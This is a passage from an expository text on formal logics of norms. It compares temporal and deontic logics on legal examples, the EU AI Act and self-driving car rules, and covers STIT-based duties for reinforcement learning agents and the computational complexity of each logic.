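| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬F destroy))) |

Governatori's run is not fully compliant, because the company collects personal information without an order at step 1. The run satisfies the first two parts of the formula for weak compliance, since this is the only unauthorised collection and the company destroys the information at step 2. But the third part is false at step 1, where *medical* is true and *order* is false. This also makes the formula for violating runs true, so the formulas classify the run as the lawyers do. If we remove *medical* from step 1, the run becomes weakly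 compliant, which is also correct.

A run is violating if, without an order, the company collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. Any other run is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information without an order, and fully compliant if it doesn't.

F destroy still doesn't express the Act's requirement that the company destroy the information *before accessing it*. Alechina and her co-authors keep Governatori's atomic statement so that the two translations are easy to compare, but they would prefer ¬read U destroyed. They also note that a real law would set a time limit.

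### Who does the legal reasoning

Governatori had already conceded in 2015 that his example defeats only one translation into LTL. He accepted that someone could find all the runs of a system that break no norm and construct formulas from them. But he considered this useless, because people would first have to work out which norms apply at which times and which runs break them. He added that if the formulas come from the system they are meant to check, the check always succeeds and we learn nothing from it.

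The complaint that the checks are circular doesn't apply to the three formulas, because they come from the text of the Act and can fail, as they do on his run. The complaint that people do the reasoning is more serious. Where section 3 refers to being "permitted to collect personal information", the formulas have only *order*. Somebody had to infer, as the lawyers did, that a court order is the only source of that permission and that destroying the information doesn't confer it. The formulas contain only the result of that inference.

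Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that a person's consent also makes collection legal. The wording of section 3 stays the same, but its effect changes, because consent now also allows the collection of medical information. Whoever maintains the formulas has to replace all five occurrences of *order* with *order* ∨ *consent*.

An extra atomic statement reduces this work. Let *banned* mean that collecting personal information is forbidden, and write

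G(banned ↔ ¬order) ∧ G(banned → ¬medical)

The amendment now affects only the first half. On Governatori's run, *banned* stays true at step 1 although the company breaks the ban, so the second half is correctly false. This is a variation on the violation marker. According to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, researchers used that marker in dynamic logic, a logic of actions, before they used it in CTL*. But LTL treats *banned* like any other atomic statement. All its legal meaning comes from the formula G(banned ↔ ¬order), and whoever writes that formula must know every exception to section 1.

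Such translations are easy to get wrong. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* illustrates the use of LTL with a rule for banks: the risk must be low before an account is opened, and otherwise the bank doesn't open it. The formula it gives amounts to

G(grant → low) ∧ G(deny → high)

The second half means that the bank refuses only high-risk customers. The English rule doesn't require this, since it also lets the bank turn away a low-risk customer. If the bank did so, a model checker would wrongly report a violation, because the translator has added a duty not to refuse low-risk customers.

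Governatori also defends his use of F. He agrees that it produces odd results, but says that if permission is the absence of a prohibition, F is the natural choice, and that without it LTL has no permissions. He argues that most real laws need permissions because they help determine which obligations are in force. But this defence doesn't fit his own account of the Act, which says that its permissions are strong ones that override prohibitions. The absence of a prohibition is only weak permission.

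Governatori remarks at the end of his paper that the paradox also arises in SDL. The law treats a compensated violation as more or less legal. The compensated violation is therefore permitted in any logic where something is permitted whenever it is true in at least one legal state. In SDL, if *collect* and *destroy* are both true in one of the ideal worlds, then P collect is true, and the fourth norm yields P medical. Governatori conjectures that other logics with this account of permission have the same problem. If so, the paradox has less to do with temporal logic than with his second premise.

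He nevertheless kept arguing against temporal logic. In the abstract of a later talk (ACSW, *Professor Guido Governatori*), he claims that it either leaves out some aspects of normative reasoning or gives verdicts that conflict with the law.

### A proof that no LTL formula is an obligation

In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni took a position between the two in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish an explicit representation of norms, which would be an LTL operator that behaves like an obligation, from an implicit one, a formula that describes the runs on which no norm is broken. They claim to prove that an explicit representation is impossible, while an implicit one is often available.

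The proof concerns maintenance obligations of the form O(p|q), "p is obligatory when q". A run violates O(p|q) if it contains a state where q is true and p is false, and otherwise complies with it. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with every permission. The conjecture they set out to refute has two parts:

- For an obligation O(p|q), we can construct an LTL formula θ that directly represents it.
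- A run complies with O(p|q) if and only if θ is true of the run.

They also assume that the agent can comply with at least one obligation. The proof is short:

1. Take an obligation O(p|q) and a run that complies with it.
2. By the conjecture, θ is true of this run.
3. Since θ represents "p is obligatory when q", ¬θ represents "p is not obligatory when q".
4. "p is not obligatory when q" is a permission, so the run complies with it.
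5. Therefore ¬θ is true of the run.
6. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other.

The proof's weak point is line 5, the step from "the run complies with this permission" to "the formula for this permission is true". The conjecture allows that step for obligations but doesn't mention permissions. The conjecture's second part is easy to satisfy on its own, because G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(p|q). Whether the proof works therefore depends on what "directly represents" means. It works if the phrase means that ¬θ must represent the absence of the obligation and, like θ, be true of exactly the runs that comply with what it represents.

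There is little reason to want that second condition. If a company never collects medical information, its run complies with a permission to collect it, but also with a prohibition on collecting it, so compliance doesn't show that the company has the permission. Neufeld and colleagues themselves point out that an obligation and the permission to do the opposite can't both be true, although a run can comply with both.

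The proof relies only on the fact that a formula and its negation are never both true of the same run. Adding operators to LTL therefore wouldn't avoid the result, as long as the language kept ordinary negation. For example, the proof would also apply to linear dynamic logic, a more powerful language that can express the duty to report at every second step.

The proof doesn't apply to SDL, because SDL doesn't equate the truth of an obligation with compliance. Deontic logics of this type usually reject Op → p, as a paper in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) notes, so O¬medical stays true when the company breaks it. If we required Op to be true exactly where the agent complies with it, and ¬Op likewise, the same proof would show that SDL has no obligation operator either.

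The theorem therefore shows that no formula can both state that an obligation exists and test whether somebody complies with it, if its negation must do the same for the corresponding permission. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) cites David Makinson, who observed that deontic logicians tend to overlook a related distinction between declarative sentences, which can be true or false, and norms, which instead impose or permit something. The claim that a norm exists can be true or false, and so can the separate claim that somebody has obeyed it.

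A simpler argument, which doesn't involve compliance, does show a limit of LTL. An ordinary run, like that of the robot on rails, contains no information about which norms exist. A company's run can be the same whether or not its country has the Privacy Act, and then no LTL formula can distinguish the two cases unless the designer adds an atomic statement such as *banned*.

For the implicit representation, Neufeld and colleagues write a single obligation as G(q → p) and add exceptions to its condition. They consider this tedious for a large set of norms but not impossible. In some cases no suitable formula exists, because LTL cannot describe every set of runs.

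They also have a program that uses defeasible deontic logic (DDL) for the legal reasoning and writes the resulting compliance formula in LTL. This partly answers Governatori, since people no longer have to work out every exception, but it also supports his view that LTL shouldn't be used for that reasoning. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later reported success with exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations in a version of LTL for finite runs (*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, 2024).

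### Deriving norms or recognising violations

The participants agree that G and F don't mean "obligatory" and "permitted", and that some LTL formulas can distinguish runs that are legal under the Privacy Act from illegal ones. They disagree about what a formal language for norms has to do. Governatori wants to be able to write the norms in it more or less as the law states them and derive which ones apply in a given situation. Alechina and her co-authors only require that it let us recognise violations.

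DDL can do the derivation. The fourth norm becomes the rule P collect ⇒ P medical. If the company has no court order, no rule supports P collect, so the exception doesn't apply and the prohibition on *medical* stands. After the amendment about consent, the hospital-style rule consent ⇒ P collect would be enough, and the rule about medical information would need no change. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* also derives the norms in force, by factual detachment. (It calls the conditional norm "explicit" and the resulting obligation "implicit", which is unrelated to the distinction that Neufeld and colleagues make.)

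At the other extreme, Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, define compliance as the truth of an LTL formula on a record of events. They say they "completely ignore normative concepts" such as obligations and powers. Their main result is a translation of any LTL formula into a logic program that generates expectations about which events should and should not happen, and compares them with the record. The translation preserves the formula's verdicts, which is all their definition of compliance requires, but the program also misses any exception in the law that the formula misses.

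The two tasks overlap. In LTL, G(¬order → ¬medical) and the fact that there is no order imply ¬medical, so a company that wants to comply can find out in advance that it must not collect medical information. But once the company has collected it, the formula and the facts are inconsistent, so every statement follows from them and the company gets no useful advice. This is a problem for a lawyer who has to advise a company after it has broken the law, but not for an auditor who sorts last year's records.

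### What the EU AI Act requires

Governatori's statute is fictional, so it is worth comparing it with a real one. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, a paper written with Christoph Benzmüller, examines the European Union's law on AI systems, which came into force in August 2024. The analysis finds obligations ("shall"), prohibitions ("shall not") and permissions ("may" or "is empowered to"), often combined with other things that a logic would have to express:

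| Article | Rule, in short | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Police may not use real-time biometric identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for certain aims | an exception and a vague condition |
| 20 | A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | a broken duty, beliefs and time |
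| 23 | An importer must verify that a high-risk system conforms before placing it on the market | time and a particular agent |
| 36 | If an organisation that assesses AI systems no longer meets the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status | one agent's duty after another agent's failure |

Many of these rules have simple compliance formulas. For Article 23, ¬market W verified is enough. Article 20 can be written as G(suspects → correct), where *suspects* means that the provider has reason to think its system doesn't conform. This formula treats *suspects* as atomic, but whether it is true depends on what the rest of the Act requires, much as section 3 of the Privacy Act depends on section 1. A program that checks records can take *suspects* as given, but one that advises the provider has to apply the other rules first, so a logic that can derive one norm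 from another is more useful there.

Permissions cause the same difficulty here as in the Privacy Act. Under Article 30, authorities may approve only organisations that have satisfied the requirements. The formula G(approve → satisfied) expresses the word "only", but it would also be true if no authority had the power to approve any organisation.

The analysis also shows that people who use deontic logic still have to do legal reasoning. To fit Article 20 into the pattern of Chisholm's paradox, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add an implicit rule that if a system complies, the provider must not take corrective action. They acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading. "Must not" prohibits the action, while "need not" only means there is no duty to take it, and no logic can determine which the law means.

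Article 36 is ambiguous in a similar way. Read strictly, the Act requires an organisation to meet the requirements before the authority approves it. An organisation that stops meeting them later hasn't necessarily broken that duty, so the authority's duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional one. But if we read the Act as requiring the organisation to go on meeting them, the duty to investigate is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Governatori's complaint that people must reason before they can write the formulas therefore applies to deontic logic as well. A logic like DDL can take over the later step of working out how the norms affect each other.

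Lawniczak and Benzmüller also tried several logics in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people build and check proofs. SDL was adequate for parts of Article 5, and a dyadic deontic logic handled those parts as well as selected contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the program proved that a hypothetical AI system was prohibited. When they left out some of the facts, it correctly found a counterexample.

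Combining several features was much harder. For a logic with time, obligation and agency, the program couldn't find a model to confirm that their encoding was consistent. When they tried two ways of adding agents to the dyadic logic, it found models with at most two possible worlds for one version and one world for the other. They haven't yet tested beliefs, exceptions or vague conditions. Even their version of Article 20 makes the duty depend on whether the system complies, rather than on what the provider has reason to believe.

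None of the 46 studies in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, whether they used temporal or deontic logic, claimed to have formalised a whole law. Governatori demands that a logic derive which norms are in force. This is reasonable for a statute like the AI Act, but so far the evidence that deontic logics can do it comes from selected articles of legislation.

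## What an agent ought to do

Most of the formulas so far specify what should happen but not who should make it happen, so a nurse can make the robot's compliance formula true by doing the robot's work. To work out what a particular machine must do, an engineer needs a logic that connects duties with the choices available to that machine.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, separate four statements about a self-driving car:

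- The car *will* change lanes, perhaps only because it hits a slippery patch.
- The car *can* change lanes, whether or not it does.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes, so its own action ensures the change.
- The car *ought to* change lanes, though it may fail to.

No two of these are equivalent. With the atomic statement *change*, SDL, LTL and CTL* can express them as follows:

| Statement | SDL | LTL | CTL* |
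|---|---|---|---|
| will | no future tense | F change | F change |
| can | no | no | EF change, roughly |
| sees to it that | no | no | no |
| ought to | O change, without time or agent | no | only with a violation marker |

The CTL* formula EF change only approximates "can", because it is also true of a car that cannot steer but might slide into the next lane.

### Moments, histories and choices

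STIT logic adds agents' choices to a branching tree of possible futures. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete branch. At each moment, an agent's possible actions divide the histories passing through that moment into separate sets. When the agent acts, it rules out every history outside the chosen set. Chance, other agents and the agent's own later choices determine which of the remaining histories happens.

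*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) lists three conditions on these sets. Every history belongs to exactly one of them. No agent can take away an option that another agent has at the same moment. Two histories that don't separate until later belong to the same set, because nobody can choose between them yet.

A formula is true or false at a moment on a particular history. The formula [a] p means "agent a sees to it that p", and it is true when p is true on every history in the set that a has chosen.

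The philosopher John Horty has an example that shows how this works. Someone with 5 dollars can gamble them or refrain. A gambler ends up with 10 dollars or nothing:

| History | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| win | gamble | 10 |
| lose | gamble | 0 |
| keep | refrain | 5 |

On the first history, the agent wins, but [a] win is false because the same action could have led to a loss. The formula [a] gamble is true. E win is also true because winning is possible, but E[a] win is false because no action guarantees a win.

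CTL* cannot make this distinction. Suppose the agent could rig the game and choose whether to win or lose. The tree and its atomic statements would stay the same, so every CTL* formula would keep its truth value, but E[a] win would now be true. To express the difference in CTL*, the designer would have to add atomic statements that name the actions.

The formula [a] p is true whenever p is inevitable, so everyone "sees to it" that the sun rises. A stricter operator, Dp ("a deliberately sees to it that p"), also requires that p could have failed to happen. It is short for [a] p ∧ ¬Ap.

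### Ought to be and ought to do

If we replace SDL's worlds with histories, the only ideal history in the gambling example is the one where the agent wins 10 dollars. The agent gambles on that history, so O gamble and O[a] gamble are both true. The second formula means that it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles. The violation marker V gives the same result in CTL* if it marks every history except the best.

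It doesn't follow that the agent ought to gamble, because both the best and the worst outcomes require gambling, and we aren't told how likely each is. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Horty therefore rejects the view that "a ought to see to it that p" means "it ought to be that a sees to it that p". The first kind of statement needs its own operator and is written here as Oₐp.

Horty's logic for this operator is Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU). In the version that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, CTL* formulas describe states of affairs and Oₐ expresses duty. Duties follow from the values of histories:

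1. A value function gives each history a number.
2. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is worth at least as much as every history the other leaves open.
3. An action dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true.
4. Oₐp is true at a moment when every undominated action guarantees p.

Suppose a car can stay in its lane or change, and the values also depend on a second car:

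| | Second car brakes | Second car speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 2 |
| Change | 4 | 1 |

Staying is better in both columns, so it dominates changing, and the car ought to stay. In the gambling example, neither action dominates the other, because refraining yields 5 and gambling yields either 0 or 10. The agent therefore has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain, although it ought to be the case that the agent gambles.

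The 2020 paper uses DAU to derive a contrary-to-duty obligation. A car is behind a slower one and can overtake only by using the oncoming lane. Staying behind has the higher value, so the car ought to stay behind. If it pulls out anyway, the best histories from then on are those where it soon returns to its lane, so a duty to return follows without a separate rule for the violation.

The method also produces duties that nobody intended. If staying behind the slower car happens to keep the motor's energy use within some limit, the car has a duty to stay within that limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because staying within the limit is necessary for reaching a best history.

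Permission is the dual of duty, as in SDL, so Pₐp is short for ¬Oₐ¬p. It requires only that some undominated action leave p possible. In the gambling example, Pₐ win is true, although the agent can't ensure a win. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain permission as being able to ensure p without violating any duty, which is a stronger condition. The formula that fits their explanation in this example is Pₐ[a] win, which is false.

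### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested DAU on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. In short, they are:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut into a lane recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way unless others give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
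5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. Don't wait forever for a perfect gap to change lanes.

They considered rules 4 and 5 too vague to formalise. The others required decisions that the English wording conceals.

The obvious formula for rule 1 is Oₐ¬crash. This duty lapses whenever no action can guarantee ¬crash. That happens when a crash is inevitable, but also when one is merely possible whatever the car does, which is usually the case over a long journey. The alternative, Oₐ¬D crash, requires the car not to deliberately ensure a crash. This duty remains in force throughout the journey, but it is very weak, since a car that makes a crash likely but not certain still fulfils it.

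For rule 3, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried Oₐ(¬proceed ∨ yielded), where *yielded* means that all the other cars have given way. They rejected it because of what happens when a car skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding. The first alternative is then impossible, so the car has a duty to see to it that everyone else gives way. Their replacement is

OₐG(¬granted → ¬proceed)

where *granted* means that the car has the right of way. This doesn't seem to solve the problem. The part in brackets is equivalent to ¬proceed ∨ granted, so a skidding car now has a duty to see to it that it has the right of way. They also add a duty for the cars as a group to give the right of way to one of them, since traffic would otherwise stop.

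The 2020 paper treats Rule 6 as a duty to refrain from waiting for the perfect gap, while the 2021 paper treats it as a permission not to wait. A cautious car that always waits violates the 2020 version but not the 2021 version.

They also derived a consequence of RSS that they call undesirable. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others, not for accidents between two other cars. But a car can contribute to such accidents, for instance by braking repeatedly until the driver behind brakes too and a third car runs into that driver. Let *pileup* be an accident of this kind. D¬D pileup means that the car refrains from causing it. According to Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

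D¬D¬D pileup ↔ D pileup

So RSS allows cars to bring about accidents between others.

The equivalence is valid, but the conclusion depends more on how Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS than on the logic. If the rules impose no duty concerning other cars' accidents, it is already clear that they don't forbid causing one. D pileup also describes the braking example poorly, because it requires the car to guarantee the accident whatever the other drivers do, and an attentive driver could still stop in time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the car can bring about the accident.

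### Checking whether a car has a duty

The model checker for DAU tests whether a system *has* a duty, which it may or may not fulfil. The designer supplies a transition system whose arrows carry actions and weights, and a rule for combining the weights along a run into one value. If each weight is the time to a possible collision, for example, the value of a run can be the smallest weight on it. The algorithm for checking Oₐp then has four steps:

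1. For each action available now, build a copy of the system that starts with that action.
2. Compute the lowest and highest value of any run in each copy.
3. Discard an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest value.
4. Use an ordinary CTL* model checker to test whether Ap is true in the copy for each remaining action. If it is true in all of them, the agent has the duty.

In the gambling example, the ranges are 0 to 10 for gambling and 5 to 5 for refraining. Neither lies entirely below the other, so both actions remain. However, when there are other agents, comparing whole ranges can miss cases where one action dominates another. In the table with two cars, staying has the range 2 to 5 and changing has the range 1 to 4. These overlap, so step 3 keeps both actions and the algorithm misses the duty to stay.

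The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python and applied it to a controller for joining and leaving a highway, but reported no run times for it.

Model checking showed that the car could enter the highway and could reach the exit within four steps, and that at least one run contained no collision. But the car had a duty to avoid collisions only in the state where it had abandoned its attempt to enter. In every other state, a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did, so no action guaranteed G¬collision. Even the conditional duty to avoid collisions given that there are none was false. In the dyadic logic that ranks worlds, O(p|p) is true whenever p is possible, but DAU requires the agent to be able to guarantee p by itself.

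Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision was possible only if the car refused to yield and a second car drove aggressively. They gave yielding a high weight, and the car now had the duty OₐX¬collision in the state just before a possible collision. When they changed the weights to make refusing to yield an optimal action, the car lost this duty and gained a permission to drive aggressively. In another test, weights that favoured considerate driving removed an ambulance's permission to leave the highway early.

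### Adding probabilities

DAU ignores how likely each outcome is, so it yields no duty either way when a gamble has good odds. Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) compares actions by their average value, weighted by probability. If the chance of winning is 60%, gambling is worth 6 dollars on average and the agent ought to gamble. If the chance is 40%, gambling is worth 4 dollars and the agent ought to refrain.

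In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) apply EAU to programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The usual model for such a program is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and earns a reward. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

Duties that depend only on the present action are too weak for this purpose. Suppose the hospital robot is two corridors from the laboratory. Entering the first corridor doesn't guarantee delivery, because the robot could still turn back, so OₐF lab is false even if delivery has by far the highest value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add *strategic* duties, which are whatever the agent guarantees by following its optimal policy from now on.

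Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker finds an optimal policy, deletes every action that the policy doesn't choose, and tests the formula on what is left. If several policies are optimal, it picks one, although the definition requires all of them to satisfy the formula. For a gamble at even odds, the program would report a duty to gamble or a duty to refrain, depending on its tie-breaking rule, even though neither duty exists. They note that checking every optimal policy would fix this.

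The test model, a cart that balances a pole, had 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. On an older laptop processor, the program took 21 to 25 seconds to check a strategic duty. It took 47 to 63 seconds to check whether the agent had any strategy that ensured a given result, because that check covers the whole model and not just one policy.

In another experiment, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 elsewhere. The engineers want it to avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75, but the safe route is almost twice as long. Two methods start from the policy with the highest reward and adjust the drone's choices step by step. The first balances reward against safety at every step. The second improves safety when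 the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, and reward otherwise.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Balanced steps | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating steps | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method thus gave up safety beyond the required level in return for about 10% more reward.

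They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. When a checkpoint has a high reward, the drone ought to reach it at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6 and try again. They tested this by moving the drone north and running the model checker from there.

Another test used 24 random grids where the agent had to discover the rewards itself. Coins earned points, but the agent was supposed to avoid them with probability at least 0.75. One version of the agent learned only from rewards, while a filter blocked forbidden moves. When the filter was removed, this agent's average probability of avoiding coins was below 0.2, because it had never learned to avoid them. With the alternating method, the probability rose during training but levelled off below 0.75.

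### Where the values come from

One objection to DAU and EAU is that the duties they derive are only as good as the value function. The highway car lost its duty to avoid a collision when a few weights changed. The drone is a worse case, because its highest-reward policy almost always crosses the playground, so by the definition of a strategic duty, it ought to cross the playground with high probability. An agent that always follows an optimal policy can never violate a duty in EAU, even if its rewards are badly designed.

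Shea-Blymyer and Abbas offer a partial answer. Designers can use the model checker to see which duties their weights imply and correct any mistakes. But in the 2024 paper they concede that rewards may not produce the duties a designer wants, because a reward has to balance several requirements and is hard to get right. So they changed the drone's policy and left its reward alone. The engineers wrote the duty to avoid the playground as a formula, and the value function played no part in justifying it.

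Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to reconcile this approach with EAU. In their example, a home-care robot earns rewards for quickly reminding someone to take medication, helping with a shower and making breakfast. Its norms concern the order of these tasks, with exceptions for fasting days, and permit the person to linger over coffee. They distinguish the explicit reward for the tasks from an implicit reward that would generate the duties. The robot should follow a policy that earns the most explicit reward among those that are optimal for the implicit one.

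Nobody writes down the second reward, and it may not exist in the usual form. For some LTL requirements, no reward that depends only on the current state makes the optimal policy comply, and Makarova and Abbas suspect the same is true of their probabilistic formulas. A designer would then have to assign values to whole histories, and would need a logical rule for deciding which histories are best. They acknowledge that this is circular, because the values are supposed to determine the duties, but the designer has to know the duties to assign the values. The violation marker has the same problem.

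Their algorithm does not use the second reward. It starts from a policy that satisfies the required formula. For each state, it lists the actions that keep the probability of satisfying the formula high enough, and switches to the one with the best expected reward. They prove that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no permissible change to a single action can improve it.

The proof seems to have a gap, because the algorithm tests a new action using probabilities calculated for the old policy. Suppose the robot's policy is to deliver its sample, but it could earn more reward by first visiting a corridor that leads back to its current position. Under the old policy it would return from the corridor and deliver, so the test accepts the visit. After the switch, the robot visits the corridor every time it returns and never delivers. A final check of the policy would catch this, and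 Makarova and Abbas included one in their evaluation.

The experiments used two small MDPs, one with four states and one with six, and compared the algorithm's results with the best policy found by trying every policy. The algorithm found the best policy for the smaller MDP but got stuck on a worse one for the larger. Occasional random actions helped it escape. For a formula that required the agent to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with its most successful setting. Each of the timed cases took less than 0.2 seconds, but with so few states these times are weak evidence of how fast the algorithm would run on practical systems.

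### Rights and powers

STIT logic can express duties without a value function. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding label at least one of each agent's actions as allowed at every moment. Oₐp is true when p is true on every history that is possible if a takes an allowed action. This avoids the objection about values, but somebody still has to decide which actions are allowed.

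Rong and Ding use the logic to analyse the legal relations described by the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. If someone has a *claim* against agent a to an apology, a has a *duty* to that person to apologise. The formula for both is Oₐ apologise, which doesn't record to whom a owes the apology. A *privilege* to publish a paper is the absence of a duty not to publish it. Rong and Ding point out that this could mean either ¬Oₐ¬publish or ¬Oₐ¬[a] publish, which is the same ambiguity as in DAU's permission. The ambiguity disappears if publishing is always a's own doing.

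A *power* is an ability to change such relations. If a seller x offers a phone to a buyer a, neither has a duty yet, but the buyer can create duties for both by accepting:

E[a]X(Oₐ pay ∧ Oₓ deliver)

The operator X is necessary because an agent's present duties in this logic don't depend on what anyone does at the present moment. Rong and Ding admit that X is somewhat arbitrary, since a power could also take effect two steps later. They also admit that E expresses what is physically possible, whereas a legal power is something else. To get closer to legal power, they suggest a formula that attaches a consequence to an action. For a hospital h whose robot r signs for deliveries, it would be

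AG([r] sign → XOₕ pay)

This can be true together with Oᵣ¬sign, so the logic can represent a robot that must not sign but whose signature still binds the hospital. It does not need an extra atomic statement for the debt to do this.

Rong and Ding give axioms for the logic and prove that the provable formulas are exactly the valid ones. Their proof reduces infinite models to finite ones, which also shows that the logic is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any formula is valid. For a closely related logic, however, the worst-case complexity is doubly exponential.

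## What it costs to decide questions in each logic

If a program's running time were doubly exponential, say 2^(2ⁿ) steps for a formula with n symbols, it would need about 4 billion steps for 5 symbols and a 309-digit number of steps for 10. But such a bound describes only the hardest formulas of each length, and many questions about norms are far easier.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory a program needs grows with the length of the input:

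- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, for example in n² steps for an input of length n. (This P has nothing to do with permission.)
- NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.
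- 2EXPTIME contains those that a program can solve in doubly exponential time.
- A non-elementary problem needs more time than any fixed stack of exponents allows, so even 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) steps are too few for long inputs.
- An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve for every input.

The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability in propositional logic, where an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true proves a "yes" answer. Problems in coNP have short proofs for "no" answers instead.

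Each class from P to 2EXPTIME contains the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if a program can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. All known algorithms for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every algorithm must. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proved to require more than polynomial time in the worst case.

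### Satisfiability, model checking and synthesis

| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| SDL | PSPACE-complete | P-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | P-complete |
| CTL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The entry for SDL's satisfiability goes back to Richard Ladner's 1977 work. *Satisfiability problems on sums of Kripke frames* (2020) states his theorem that every logic that has one modal operator and is contained in S4 is PSPACE-hard. SDL is such a logic, because S4 has the axiom "if it is necessary, it is true", and SDL's second axiom follows from that. Hemaspaandra's *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic* confirms that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for models where every world has at least one successor, which are the models of SDL.

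A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved both LTL results in 1985. *Model checking* (2019) reports these and the CTL results. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) shows that CTL model checking is P-complete even with a single temporal operator. That result also gives the entry for SDL, because if we draw an arrow from each world to its ideal worlds, O means the same as AX and P the same as EX.

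Satisfiability for CTL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. Moshe Vardi and Larry Stockmeyer proved the lower bound in 1985, a result cited in *The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators* (2015), and E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla later proved the matching upper bound. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL formulas is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

Which of these logics is more tractable depends on the question. Checking whether norms are consistent is harder in CTL than in LTL, but checking whether a robot complies with them is easier. In LTL, the complexity rises from PSPACE for checking a robot to 2EXPTIME for constructing one that satisfies the same formulas.

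### Duties about duties

To test whether a set of facts, duties and permissions is consistent in SDL, a program can use a method that Hemaspaandra adapts from Ladner:

1. Check that the facts don't contradict each other.
2. For each permission Pq, check that q can be true together with everything that is obligatory.
3. If there are no permissions, check that everything obligatory can be true together.

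Suppose the hospital's norms are O lab, O¬ward and P chime. In step 2, the program checks whether lab ∧ ¬ward ∧ chime can be true, which it can. If P ward replaces P chime, the program checks lab ∧ ¬ward ∧ ward, which cannot be true, so the norms are inconsistent. If the norms contain "or", the program has to try the alternatives.

When no duty or permission contains another, each check involves only ordinary propositional logic. A description of the actual world and one ideal world for each permission is enough to prove that the norms are consistent. This description is short and easy to check, so deciding consistency is in NP.

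Nested norms can require many more worlds. Translated into the notation of duties and permissions, Hemaspaandra's example is

P OO p₁ ∧ P OO¬p₁ ∧ O(P O p₂ ∧ P O¬p₂) ∧ OO(P p₃ ∧ P¬p₃)

If this formula is true, then each of the eight combinations of truth values for p₁, p₂ and p₃ occurs at some world three steps away. The version with n levels requires 2ⁿ worlds, although its length is only polynomial in n. The method above still needs only polynomial memory, because it can examine one permission at a time and reuse the space.

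Nesting also makes the problem PSPACE-hard. *On the Complexity of Elementary Modal Logics* (2008) explains that Ladner translated quantified Boolean formulas into modal ones. A quantified Boolean formula is a statement such as "for every value of p there is a value of q for which the following is true", and deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. Each quantifier adds a level of nesting to the translation.

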